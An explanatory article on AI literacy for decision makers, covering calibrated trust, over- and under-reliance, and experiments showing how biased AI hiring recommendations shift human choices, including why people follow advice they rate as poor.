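# AI literacy for decision makers: judging AI advice and recognising unfamiliar bias

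## What reliance, calibrated trust and AI literacy mean

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill that people need to use AI systems, judge their output and understand their limits and risks. Judging output matters most for people who hire, diagnose, lend or sentence, because they now often receive AI advice, which is output that an AI system offers to a person who makes the final decision. For example, hiring software might display "recommended" or "not recommended" beside each resume, and a manager reads both before deciding whom to interview. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 people a roughly similar resume-screening task, with recommendations from a biased system.

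### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

How the manager feels about the software, what the manager does with its verdicts and how good those verdicts are can all come apart.

Trust is an attitude. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) describes it as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour. A manager who interviews the people hiring software recommends and turns down the rest is relying on the software, whatever they think of it. Trustworthiness is a property of the software itself. Haritz, Krone and Liebig, in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), separate it from the user's "subjective trust" and point out that policy documents on trustworthy AI mostly concern the system, while research on users concerns the attitude.

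Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They draw on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who proposed that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on a system they don't trust much. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A manager with two hundred resumes and one free afternoon may follow an AI's verdicts despite considering them mediocre.

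In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated moderately (0.425) with how often they followed its advice. The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a questionnaire is a weak guide to what any particular person will do.

### Advice that is right or wrong, followed or rejected

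Whether it is good to follow advice depends on whether the advice is right. Each resume therefore has four possible outcomes, because the advice can be right or wrong and the decision maker can follow or reject it.

| | The manager follows the advice | The manager rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

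Over-reliance means following incorrect advice. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six nonexistent cases that a language model had generated. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when the manager overrules a sound recommendation and loses a good candidate. Both terms describe what a person did, so a manager who dislikes the software can still over-rely on it.

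How often people agree with the AI is easier to count than the results in the table, but the count cannot show whether their reliance is appropriate. Suppose the software is right about 80 resumes out of 100, and each decision is a plain yes or no, so that rejecting a wrong verdict gives the right answer. Two managers each agree with the software 80% of the time. The first follows the 80 right verdicts, rejects the 20 wrong ones and makes no mistakes. The second chooses which 80 verdicts to follow without regard to whether they are right. On average, 64 of the verdicts followed will be right and 4 of the 20 rejected will be wrong, which gives the second manager 68 correct decisions.

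A third manager, who accepts all the advice, gets 80 decisions right, which is more than the second manager, but over-relies every time the advice is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that people can score well with accurate systems in general merely by complying. The paper adopts a stricter definition, under which appropriate reliance requires a person to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

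Agreement with the software's advice also doesn't show that the manager relied on it, since the manager might have chosen the same candidate without it. Researchers usually address this by having people decide on their own, then showing them the advice and letting them decide again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure. Twenty of the 22 also used novices rather than experts in the field or experienced AI users, so the results may not apply to a hospital or a personnel department.

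A higher average score for appropriate reliance does not always mean better judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) tested AI advice that drew on several kinds of data, and reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, however, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The effect of explanations on following the advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Participants may have become slightly more willing to accept advice in general, which psychologists would call a shift in threshold rather than a gain in sensitivity. Such a shift raises the overall score whenever most of the advice is right.

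Using the table requires knowing which advice was right. A radiologist can often find out from a biopsy, but a hiring manager rarely can, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Bias makes this even harder. If two applicants are equally qualified, recommending either one is defensible, and the fault appears only when the software repeatedly recommends the same sort of applicant. A reviewer who looks at one resume at a time could therefore accept every recommendation for good reason and still pass on all of the software's bias.

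### Calibrated trust, automation bias and algorithm aversion

If neither trusting nor distrusting is right in general, the sensible aim is trust that fits the system. Lee and See call this fit calibration. They call trust that exceeds what the system can do overtrust, which may lead to over-reliance, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which may lead to under-reliance. Calibrated trust is confidence that matches how often the system is right on the kind of case at hand.

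An AI system can be good at one task and poor at another. Hiring software might be excellent at checking whether a nurse holds the required licence but close to guessing when it predicts who will stay for two years. A manager with a single overall opinion of the software will trust it too little on licences and too much on retention, even if that opinion is correct on average. This manager's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because it doesn't vary with the task. They also describe temporal specificity, which is trust that changes as a system's ability changes between situations or over time. A manager who learned to trust the software last year may be wrong about it after an update. Trust can also have low resolution, meaning that a person trusts a poor tool nearly as much as a very good one.

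General wariness is no substitute for any of this. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured people's complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on the complacency scale caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. The result surprised people at the time, and it comes from only one experiment. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust when a system's ability changes, though they present this as something to investigate.

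Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. For example, when the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, nobody stepped in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Automation bias is a common cause of over-reliance, but the two are different. A manager who checks an AI's verdict carefully and still accepts it when it is wrong has over-relied on it without showing automation bias.

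Algorithm aversion, the opposite failure, is a reluctance to use algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015, and Ibrahim and colleagues apply the term to people who ignore accurate recommendations or avoid the system altogether. Past errors can cause it, as can an inflated view of one's own ability. Lee and See describe paper mills where some operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Training for decision makers has to consider both failures, because a warning that leads a manager to reject more bad advice may also lead them to reject more good advice.

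### Two definitions of AI literacy

The most detailed definition of AI literacy comes from education research. Long and Magerko (2020), in *What is AI Literacy?*, reviewed 150 documents and defined it as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool at home and at work. The 17 competencies they listed are meant for non-technical learners, including children, and do not require writing code.

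Most of the list is about what AI is or how it works. Learners should understand how a computer represents knowledge and makes decisions, what steps machine learning involves, what part people play in building a system, and how sensors supply it with information. Long and Magerko note that most existing teaching was also about how AI works.

Two competencies come closer to the manager's problem. The first is identifying which types of problem AI handles well and which it does not, and using that knowledge to decide between AI and human skill. The second is interpreting data critically and describing how training examples can affect a system's results, which would help a manager suspect that software trained on past hires might repeat past preferences. But no competency on the list covers judging whether a particular recommendation is right. Knowledge of AI's strengths and weaknesses also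 goes out of date, so a course built on it would need regular revision. In 2020, Long and Magerko named creativity and knowledge transfer among the things people still did better.

The legal definition is broader and vaguer. Article 3(56) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, risks and potential harm. The definition covers people who develop AI systems, use them at work or are affected by them, and the Act adds a related duty to support staff training. Awareness of risk is at least loosely relevant to judging output, but the definition does not mention interpreting output or deciding when to reject it.

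Other parts of the Act fill some of the gap. Recital 20, part of the explanatory text before the articles, mentions "suitable ways in which to interpret the AI system's output" among the things literacy can include. Article 14 goes further for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output when they see fit. This is much closer to what a good hiring manager does, but the article presents it as human oversight and doesn't mention literacy.

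Haritz and colleagues argue that knowing how AI works makes people better at judging what it produces. They say users need a working understanding of what a system can do, when it is likely to succeed and where it fails, and that without one they fall back on prior attitudes and superficial cues. Their argument rests on earlier research rather than on a trial of their own teaching method. It is plausible, but a manager could explain machine learning well and still not know how often this particular software is wrong about nurses.

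### The human in the loop

A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in every decision that a system helps to make. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, contrast this with a human on the loop, who supervises and steps in only when needed. They also describe arrangements that leave people out because they lack the expertise or could not react in time, as in collision detection. The hiring manager is in the loop, and so are many real ones. In survey data cited in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools say they reject no applicant without human review.

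The arrangement reassures people because they assume the reviewer will catch the system's errors. To do that, the reviewer has to notice that a verdict is wrong and be both willing and free to overrule it. A right to override guarantees only the freedom to overrule. The participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* were free to reject any advice, but they accepted about 60% of the wrong advice.

Better AI may make the people who review its advice perform worse. Kaya and Bogers describe Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good.

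Kaya and Bogers' own results are more encouraging. They analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters could look through a list of AI-recommended candidates before running their own searches. They measured fairness by whether qualified women and men had the same chance of selection. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI alone, and recruiters who went through the recommendations before searching for themselves produced the fairest lists. However, recruiters chose when to consult the AI, often according to how hard the job seemed, so the jobs where they used it may have differed from the others from the start. The search results also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, so recruiters can hardly have evened out the lists by spotting a gender bias in the recommendations and correcting it.

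## How biased AI recommendations change hiring decisions

Kaya and Bogers observed recruiters using an algorithm whose bias researchers could not adjust. Wilson and colleagues simulated the AI, so they could set in advance how strongly it favoured one racial group. They then compared people's choices with and without its advice.

### A hiring task with four equal candidates

The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept usable data from 528. Each participant worked through four scenarios, each with a short job description and five resumes, and had four minutes per scenario to choose three candidates to interview.

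Two of the five candidates were White, and two belonged to one other group: Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth had a work history written for a different occupation, and the AI never recommended him. Including him helped to hide the purpose of the study, and anyone who chose him had probably not read the resumes properly.

Participants choose three people, so anyone who passes over the unqualified candidate has to take two from one group and one from the other. Each of these decisions therefore favours one group, and someone who paid no attention to race would favour the White candidates about half the time.

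The study split its 16 jobs evenly into high-status and low-status groups because Americans tend to associate race with status. The high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, had average pay of roughly $110,000 to $135,000 a year. The low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, paid $30,000 to $35,000. Each participant saw jobs from only one group.

For each job, the researchers had ChatGPT write eight work histories, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. They signalled race through memberships and names, all of which were male. A Black candidate might have been treasurer of a Black student union, while a White candidate held the same post in a student union whose name didn't mention race.

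### Six kinds of advice

The AI marked each candidate with a green tick or a red cross. Everyone started with a scenario that had no advice, then saw three more in random order: one with neutral advice, which recommended one White and one non-White candidate, one with moderately biased advice and one with severely biased advice. For each participant, both biased scenarios were either "congruent", with bias that matched American stereotypes about race and status, or "incongruent", with bias that ran against them. Across all participants, this gave six conditions: no advice, neutral advice, and moderate and severe bias in each direction.

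With severe bias, the AI in the congruent version recommended only the two White candidates for high-status jobs and only the two non-White candidates for low-status jobs. The incongruent version did the opposite.

The researchers wanted the moderate level to reflect a bias that real software might have, so they tested three existing language models. These models convert each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The researchers ran 16,384 versions of the resumes and 128 wordings of the job descriptions through the models, and scored each resume by how closely its numbers matched those of the job. They took the top 10% of resumes for each description, counted how many belonged to White candidates, and averaged the results across models and jobs. For high-status jobs, White candidates made up 83.5% of the top group in comparisons with Black candidates and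 61.0% in comparisons with Hispanic candidates. The simulated AI favoured White candidates at these rates, and the researchers swapped the groups for the incongruent version.

The labels are confusing for low-status jobs. The real models favoured White candidates for these jobs too, so "moderate congruent" advice favours White housekeepers, contrary to the stereotype. "Severe congruent" advice favours non-White ones. The table therefore classifies advice by the group the AI favoured. It shows how often the AI's advice favoured White candidates, averaged over the three racial comparisons, and the estimated probability that participants did the same.

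| AI advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | .493 | – | .414 |
| Neutral | .500 | .488 | .500 | .537 |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | .737 | .750 | .765 | .704 |
| Moderate bias for non-White candidates | .263 | .250 | .235 | .227 |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 1.000 | .904 | 1.000 | .848 |
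| Severe bias for non-White candidates | .000 | .093 | .000 | .138 |

### What people chose

For high-status jobs, participants without AI favoured White candidates with a probability of .493. Severe congruent advice raised this to .904, and severe incongruent advice lowered it to .093. For low-status jobs, the probability was .414 without AI, .138 with severe congruent advice and .848 with severe incongruent advice.

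For high-status jobs, advice that favoured Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates moved participants about as far as advice that favoured White candidates. This is the most important part of the result, because advice against White candidates should have had much less effect if people followed biased advice only because it confirmed what they already believed. The pattern did not depend measurably on which of the three groups participants were comparing with White candidates.

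Under moderate bias, participants' choices closely matched the AI's rate. The largest gap was about six percentage points, and no gap was statistically significant. People fell clearly short of the AI's rate only under severe bias, by 9 or 10 points for high-status jobs and 14 or 15 for low-status ones. Matching averages do not prove that each person copied each recommendation, and a gap too small to detect may still exist. Some of the shifts under moderate bias were also uncertain. For low-status jobs, for example, the drop for non-White candidates from .414 without AI to .227 under moderate bias was not statistically significant.

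Participants had to choose three of the four qualified people, so each group was sure of at least one place, and a probability of .904 does not mean that White candidates received 90% of the interviews. On average, participants under that advice chose 1.9 of the two White candidates and 1.1 of the two others, so a White candidate had a 95% chance of an interview and an equally qualified non-White candidate had a 55% chance. The ratio of the second chance to the first is 0.58, and under moderate bias for White candidates it is 0.71. Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, ratios below 0.80 are unacceptable, so even the moderate level, which the researchers took from real models, would fail.

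### Limits of the experiment

The four qualified candidates were equal by design, so following the AI did not make a participant's choices worse. A participant with four good resumes, four minutes and no strong preference may have used the green ticks to break a tie, which is fairly sensible. The experiment shows that biased advice decides close calls, but not whether participants would still choose a clearly better candidate whom the AI had marked with a red cross.

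The participants were also not professional recruiters, and nobody got or lost a job. When asked how much hiring experience they had, 39.2% of participants said "a small amount", the most common answer. In an exploratory analysis, experience did not help predict people's choices, but that is weak evidence about people who screen resumes for a living. The candidates had male names, so the results don't show what would happen with female candidates.

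Participants always completed the scenario without AI first, which kept earlier advice from influencing their choices but meant that practice or fatigue could explain some of the difference between that scenario and the later ones. This is probably a minor problem, because participants made similar choices when they later received neutral advice, and practice cannot explain why opposite kinds of advice moved them in opposite directions.

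The researchers also discarded about a third of their 2,300 completed scenarios, leaving 1,526. They removed 345 because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate, which suggests that a fair number of people were reading carelessly. They removed another 429 because the AI had recommended candidates at the wrong rates in the first wave of neutral and moderate scenarios. The severe conditions, which produced the largest effects, did not have this error.

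Even participants who called the advice poor moved towards it in some conditions, so a low opinion of the advice offered only partial protection. Participants who took an implicit association test (IAT), a timed measure of mental associations, before screening resumes seemed to make somewhat less stereotypical choices.

### Recruiters on a real platform

The recruiters at Jobindex, the Danish job portal, behaved differently. Kaya and Bogers measured fairness as the ratio of a woman's chance of being selected from the portal's database to a man's, so 1 means parity. Over 27 months the ratio averaged 0.813 for candidates whom recruiters contacted without consulting the AI. It was 0.699 for the AI's own top picks, the people the portal would have contacted if it had followed the AI's list automatically. When recruiters consulted the list and then ran their own searches, the ratio for the people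 they contacted was 0.854.

If these recruiters had copied the AI as closely as the participants in the resume experiment did, the combined figure should have been near 0.70. The actual figure combines a ratio of 0.791 for candidates whom recruiters contacted from the AI's list with a ratio of 0.876 for those they found afterwards through their own searches.

Results were more even when recruiters gave candidates more attention. Among recruiters who skipped the AI, the ratio was 0.687 for candidates who appeared on the screen, 0.693 for those whose details the recruiter opened and 0.813 for those the recruiter contacted. Kaya and Bogers think deliberation explains the rise. That is plausible, but their data cover only recruiters' actions, not their reasons.

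The claim that people and AI together beat people alone is less secure, because recruiters chose when to consult the list. On the jobs where recruiters checked the list, the AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.710, compared with 0.699 over all jobs. This implies a figure of roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. So the candidates were already more balanced in the first set of jobs before any recruiter had done anything, and this could account for much of the difference between 0.813 and 0.854. (The paper's text gives that difference as 0.063, but the averages in its table are 0.041 apart.)

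A comparison within the same jobs is more reliable. In jobs where recruiters checked the AI's list, its top picks had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791. Recruiters therefore removed some but not all of the AI's imbalance.

The ratios behind these averages also varied widely between occupations. Measured against the people available in each field, the ratio for contacted candidates was 0.37 in telecommunications and 1.39 in executive management. Women were over-represented in only 13 of 87 job categories.

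### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a controlled experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The applicants were 528 real members of the public in the two countries, and the results of choosing them could be measured. They first spent five minutes adding up numbers and played a trust game, in which each borrowed 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do many sums or repay a lot. A "generic" version of each model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly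 favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, which made it less accurate, at about 85% compared with 91% or 92%.

Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 from the generic AI. Both AIs graded each characteristic, and the applicant overall, from a double minus to a double plus. Recruiters earned money for every sum that a person they hired solved correctly, and bankers earned what a borrower repaid. The researchers told everyone in the generic group that their AI took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

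The professionals mostly decided for themselves. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. In an early summary, the EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission unit behind the study, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

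*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the experiment, estimates that participants would have earned more by always following the AI. Recruiters without AI hired people who completed 59.1 sums on average, about as many as a random choice would have produced. Recruiters with the generic AI averaged 59.9, but would have reached 64.8 by following it every time. For bankers, repayments were 109.1 units without AI and 109.8 with the generic AI, but would have been 119.8 if they had always followed it. The AI's figures are probably too high, because the models had learned from the same applicants. Still, by the definitions in the previous section, these professionals under-relied on the AI.

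The AI's bias still affected participants' choices. Without AI, they slightly preferred women, choosing them over otherwise similar men about 54% of the time. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. According to the conference paper, it turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The full report is less consistent. One passage says only that the generic AI reduced the preference for women, while a more detailed analysis finds the reversal mainly among male participants. Both the paper and the report say that the generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians.

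Participants' own preferences also biased the decisions they made with the fair AI. German participants still favoured German applicants when its advice ignored nationality. Kaya and Bogers describe a similar result from Peng and colleagues, who found that giving people gender-balanced shortlists reduced gender bias in some professions, but that the bias persisted in others where people had strong preferences.

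Telling people that an AI discriminates also had little effect. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants rated the fair and generic versions as equally fair, even though the instructions explained the difference. How much people said they relied on the AI did not predict whether they followed its recommendations. In 13 follow-up interviews, professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

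### Why the results differ

In both experiments, participants who ignored the advice would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. Participants in the American experiment agreed with severely biased advice on high-status jobs about 90% of the time, while the European professionals agreed with the strongest advice about 55% of the time. The gap is too large to be due to chance.

The best explanation for the different results is probably how much other information participants had. Wilson and colleagues removed nearly every difference between the qualified candidates apart from race and the AI's verdict. The European applicants differed in age, income, education and interview score, and the researchers had asked participants beforehand which of these they cared about. A participant who valued interviews had a reason to disagree with the AI in many of the pairs. If this is right, AI advice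 has the most influence when candidates are similar, which is also when a biased choice is easiest to defend.

Disclosure does not seem to explain the difference, even though the Europeans knew that their AI discriminated and the Americans did not. If the warning had put people off, they would have followed the fair AI more often than the generic one. They did not, so whatever made the professionals resist applied to both versions.

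Professional experience may have affected the results, though neither experiment isolated its effect. The Europeans did no better than chance at judging who would be good at adding up numbers, which is not a job people are normally hired to do. Their resistance to the AI's advice seems to reflect confidence in their own judgment more than skill at spotting bad advice. Professionals in the interviews believed they were better than AI at assessing cases individually.

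Jobindex differs from both experiments because recruiters could still find other people when the AI's list was skewed. The AI suggested 100 candidates, but recruiters could also search a database of more than 180,000 resumes. For a typical job, they looked at about 106 candidates and contacted about 23. Participants in the American experiment had a fixed set of candidates, with a red cross against those the AI rejected.

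The Jobindex figures are also less of an exception than they first appear. The ratio for people contacted from the AI's list was 0.791, between the AI's 0.710 and the 0.813 that recruiters achieved on their own, as we would expect if recruiters partly relied on the AI. Only the later searches, at 0.876, did better than unaided recruiters, and that may be partly because the two sets of jobs differed.

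People can reject an AI's advice often and still be influenced by its bias. The European professionals rejected the advice nearly half the time and lost most of its benefit, but their choices still shifted toward the AI's preferences. When people reject advice without regard to whether it is biased, they reduce the influence of both good and bad advice. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends that organisations monitor the results of AI-assisted decisions and give decision makers data on their own performance and possible biases, instead of relying on each reviewer to catch bias.

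### Influence before the recommendation

All three studies examine recommendations that people can see, but generative AI can also affect a hiring decision much earlier. For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025 about how they used tools such as ChatGPT. Nearly all felt that they alone made the hiring decisions and that AI did only low-level work.

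The recruiters' descriptions of that work suggest otherwise. They used AI to write job descriptions, draft interview questions and design the scoring guides for candidates' answers. They also used it to summarise resumes and interviews, and some passed the summaries to hiring managers with little checking. One said full transcripts were available but people very rarely read them. A manager who rejects a candidate after reading such a summary chooses freely, but does so using information that an AI selected.

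Some recruiters delegated more to AI. One used an AI agent to screen applicants and said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% it approved to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent did only what she had told it to do. Another trusted her software and saw no need to double-check the candidates it filtered out, which left her no chance to overrule a wrong rejection.

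The interviews have limits. Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people to find most of their 22 participants, all of whom already used generative AI, and did not measure whether the technology changed who got hired. Even so, the recruiters' confidence is poor evidence that they were in control. They based it on having the final say, but by then AI had often helped decide which candidates and facts reached them.

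Many recruiters also had little choice about using AI. Their employers had made using it a company goal, and applicants were using it too, which had filled recruiters' inboxes with polished but unsuitable applications. Some recruiters no longer trusted resumes and had gone back to gut instinct and "vibe checks". This might reduce the AI's influence, but it would let their own biases affect decisions more.

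## Why people follow advice they call unimportant or poor

Some participants in the resume experiment followed the AI's advice closely and then called it unimportant or poor. Wilson and colleagues grouped participants by their rating of the advice, then compared each group's choices with and without severe bias. Among people who called the recommendations "not important", congruent bias (which matches stereotypes) changed the probability of favouring White candidates by only 4 percentage points on average, while incongruent bias (which contradicts them) changed it by 49.3 points. Participants who called the recommendations poor were also 44.6 points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when advice with severe incongruent bias favoured the other group.

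Across all participants, severe congruent bias shifted choices by about 34 points on average and severe incongruent bias by about 42. So people who called the advice unimportant resisted congruent bias much better than participants in general, but followed incongruent bias at least as closely. An explanation has to account for both results.

### What the ratings measured

Participants rated the advice after finishing all four scenarios, taking the IAT and answering 16 questions about the standing of racial groups. They rated how important the recommendations had been to their decisions (very, moderately or not important) and whether their quality was good, fair or poor. Each rating covered the whole survey, although everyone had seen neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice. Someone who ignored two sets of recommendations and copied the third could honestly call the advice unimportant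 overall. The questions about racial groups may also have revealed the study's purpose, which could have made people reluctant to admit following the AI.

Only about 15% of participants (roughly 80 people) chose "not important", and 8% (roughly 40) chose "poor". Each participant saw bias in only one direction, so the figures of 4 and 49.3 points come from different people, about 40 in each group if they divided evenly. The 44.6-point figure covers one direction of bias and one type of job, so it may rest on only about ten people. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as wide as that between 4 and 49.3, but either figure could easily be wrong by ten points or more.

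The way the researchers found the pattern adds to the uncertainty. They started with a statistical model that included the two ratings, IAT scores, stated beliefs about racial groups, hiring experience and familiarity with AI in hiring. They then removed predictors one at a time whenever this improved the model. Of the personal characteristics, only the two ratings remained. This procedure, called stepwise selection, uses the same data to choose predictors and estimate their effects. Predictors that look strong partly by chance are more likely to be kept, so the estimated effects of those that remain tend to be too large. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that stepwise selection is unsuitable for testing hypotheses, and use it only to identify factors worth studying further.

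Two other analyses only partly support the ratings. In one, the AI's advice, alone and in combination with the type of job, accounted for about 91% of the model's explanatory power, compared with 2.1% for the importance rating and 0.9% for the quality rating. Once we know what the AI recommended, we learn little more about a participant's choice from their opinion of the advice. The other analysis ranked stated beliefs about racial groups slightly above the importance rating, although stepwise selection had discarded those beliefs.

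### Advice as an anchor

People may move towards advice even when they think it is worthless, because it gives them a starting point, which psychologists call an anchor. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025), Collins describes the best-known demonstration, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number. People who saw 10 then estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

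Useless advice has a similar effect. In four experiments, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, told people that the advice they would receive was useless. People still moved their estimates towards it, and the effect remained when the researchers controlled for how much people had meant to use the advice. In an earlier thesis, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (2010), Schultze told people that the advice consisted of random numbers from a computer, and they still did not disregard it completely.

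Irrelevant numbers can also influence professionals. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges estimated the damages they would award for a serious injury. Those who first ruled on a motion about whether the claim met a $75,000 minimum, which was irrelevant to the size of the award, gave an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 for the other judges.

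In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, participants' final estimates fell about halfway between their independent estimates and the AI's. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure, which participants in the resume experiment also faced. However, moving halfway towards an adviser's estimate is sensible if the adviser is about as accurate as you are. Collins argues more broadly that people who have been given good reason to think an AI is accurate are not biased merely because they use its advice. This defence is weaker for someone who considers the advice poor.

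Anchoring may also be the wrong name for what happened with the resumes, because a person can move part of the way towards a number but not towards a green tick. Collins distinguishes between adjusting from an anchor and deferring to the AI unless there is a clear reason not to. Deferring fits the resume task better because the four candidates were equally qualified, so participants rarely had a clear reason to disagree.

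It could also explain why people follow advice they think is poor. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that people discount advice when they both distrust it and are confident in their own first opinion. A participant who distrusted the AI but had no favourite candidate had nothing to replace its recommendation with.

People may also have followed the advice in the resume experiment because little was at stake, but paying people to be accurate does not remove the tendency to defer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people received AI advice that was usually wrong and were free not to answer. Without payment for accuracy, they were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% for people who had no AI. Payment made those with AI advice more accurate and somewhat more willing to decline to answer, but they still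 declined far less often than people without AI.

Anchoring and deference can both explain why people followed severe incongruent advice despite having a low opinion of it. Neither explains why congruent bias barely influenced people who called the advice unimportant. Schultze and colleagues found that an anchor's effect does not depend on the quality of the advice, and there is no obvious reason why it should depend on which racial group benefits.

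### Limited insight into one's own choices

Participants may not have known that the AI had influenced them. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe the causes of their own judgments, so when asked for a reason, they give one that sounds plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned its position, and people said they had chosen it for its quality.

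Participants choosing between equally good resumes were in much the same situation. After picking the candidates with green ticks, they could easily find something in each work history to justify the choice and then conclude that the AI had not mattered.

Errors in memory may make the ratings even less accurate. *What have I just done?* found that anchors affected people's judgments of their own recent behaviour as much as their judgments of other people's behaviour. People's memory of what they did a few minutes ago is therefore less reliable than it seems. Rating the importance of advice is harder, because people also have to estimate what they would have done without it.

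Others may have known they followed the AI but preferred not to admit it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites a study by Ling and colleagues in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake.

People who rated the advice "not important" moved by 4 points under congruent bias, compared with 34 for participants in general, so their ratings matched their behaviour quite well. Under incongruent bias, they behaved more or less like everyone else, as expected if the ratings contained no information. Poor self-knowledge therefore cannot be the whole explanation unless something made it worse under incongruent bias.

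### Ratings that follow the decision

Another possible explanation is that participants' choices influenced their ratings, since they rated the advice after choosing. Someone who disagreed with the AI and chose other candidates would naturally say that its recommendations had not been important. The "not important" group would then include many people who had rejected the advice, so its average shift would be small.

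This explains the 4 points under congruent bias well. It also means that people may have resisted the advice for some other reason and given it a low rating afterwards, so the rating itself may not have protected anyone. Persuading staff to think less of AI advice might therefore not change their decisions.

The same reasoning fails under incongruent bias, where people's choices moved by 49.3 points. If they had called the advice unimportant because they had rejected it, their choices should have barely moved there either.

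### Familiar bias and reversed bias

Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise bias more easily when it is familiar. Most Americans have heard of employers preferring White applicants for well-paid jobs. A participant who saw the AI tick both White candidates for a nurse practitioner's job and reject both Black ones might recognise the pattern, ignore the advice and later call it unimportant. If the AI ticked both Black candidates and rejected both White ones, the participant might not notice the bias and might follow the advice. Wilson and colleagues support this explanation with a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, which found that people relied less on an AI's recommendations when they noticed bias in them.

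This explanation accounts for why people followed incongruent advice, but it accounts for why they then called it unimportant only if they were also unaware of its influence or unwilling to admit it. It also applies to a minority at most. Participants in general moved a long way towards congruent bias, so most of them either failed to recognise that bias or recognised it without changing their choices.

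Alternatively, participants may have noticed the reversed bias and been content to follow it. Someone who saw that the AI favoured Black candidates for management jobs might approve of this as a correction for past discrimination, and then call the advice unimportant because they felt they were acting on their own values.

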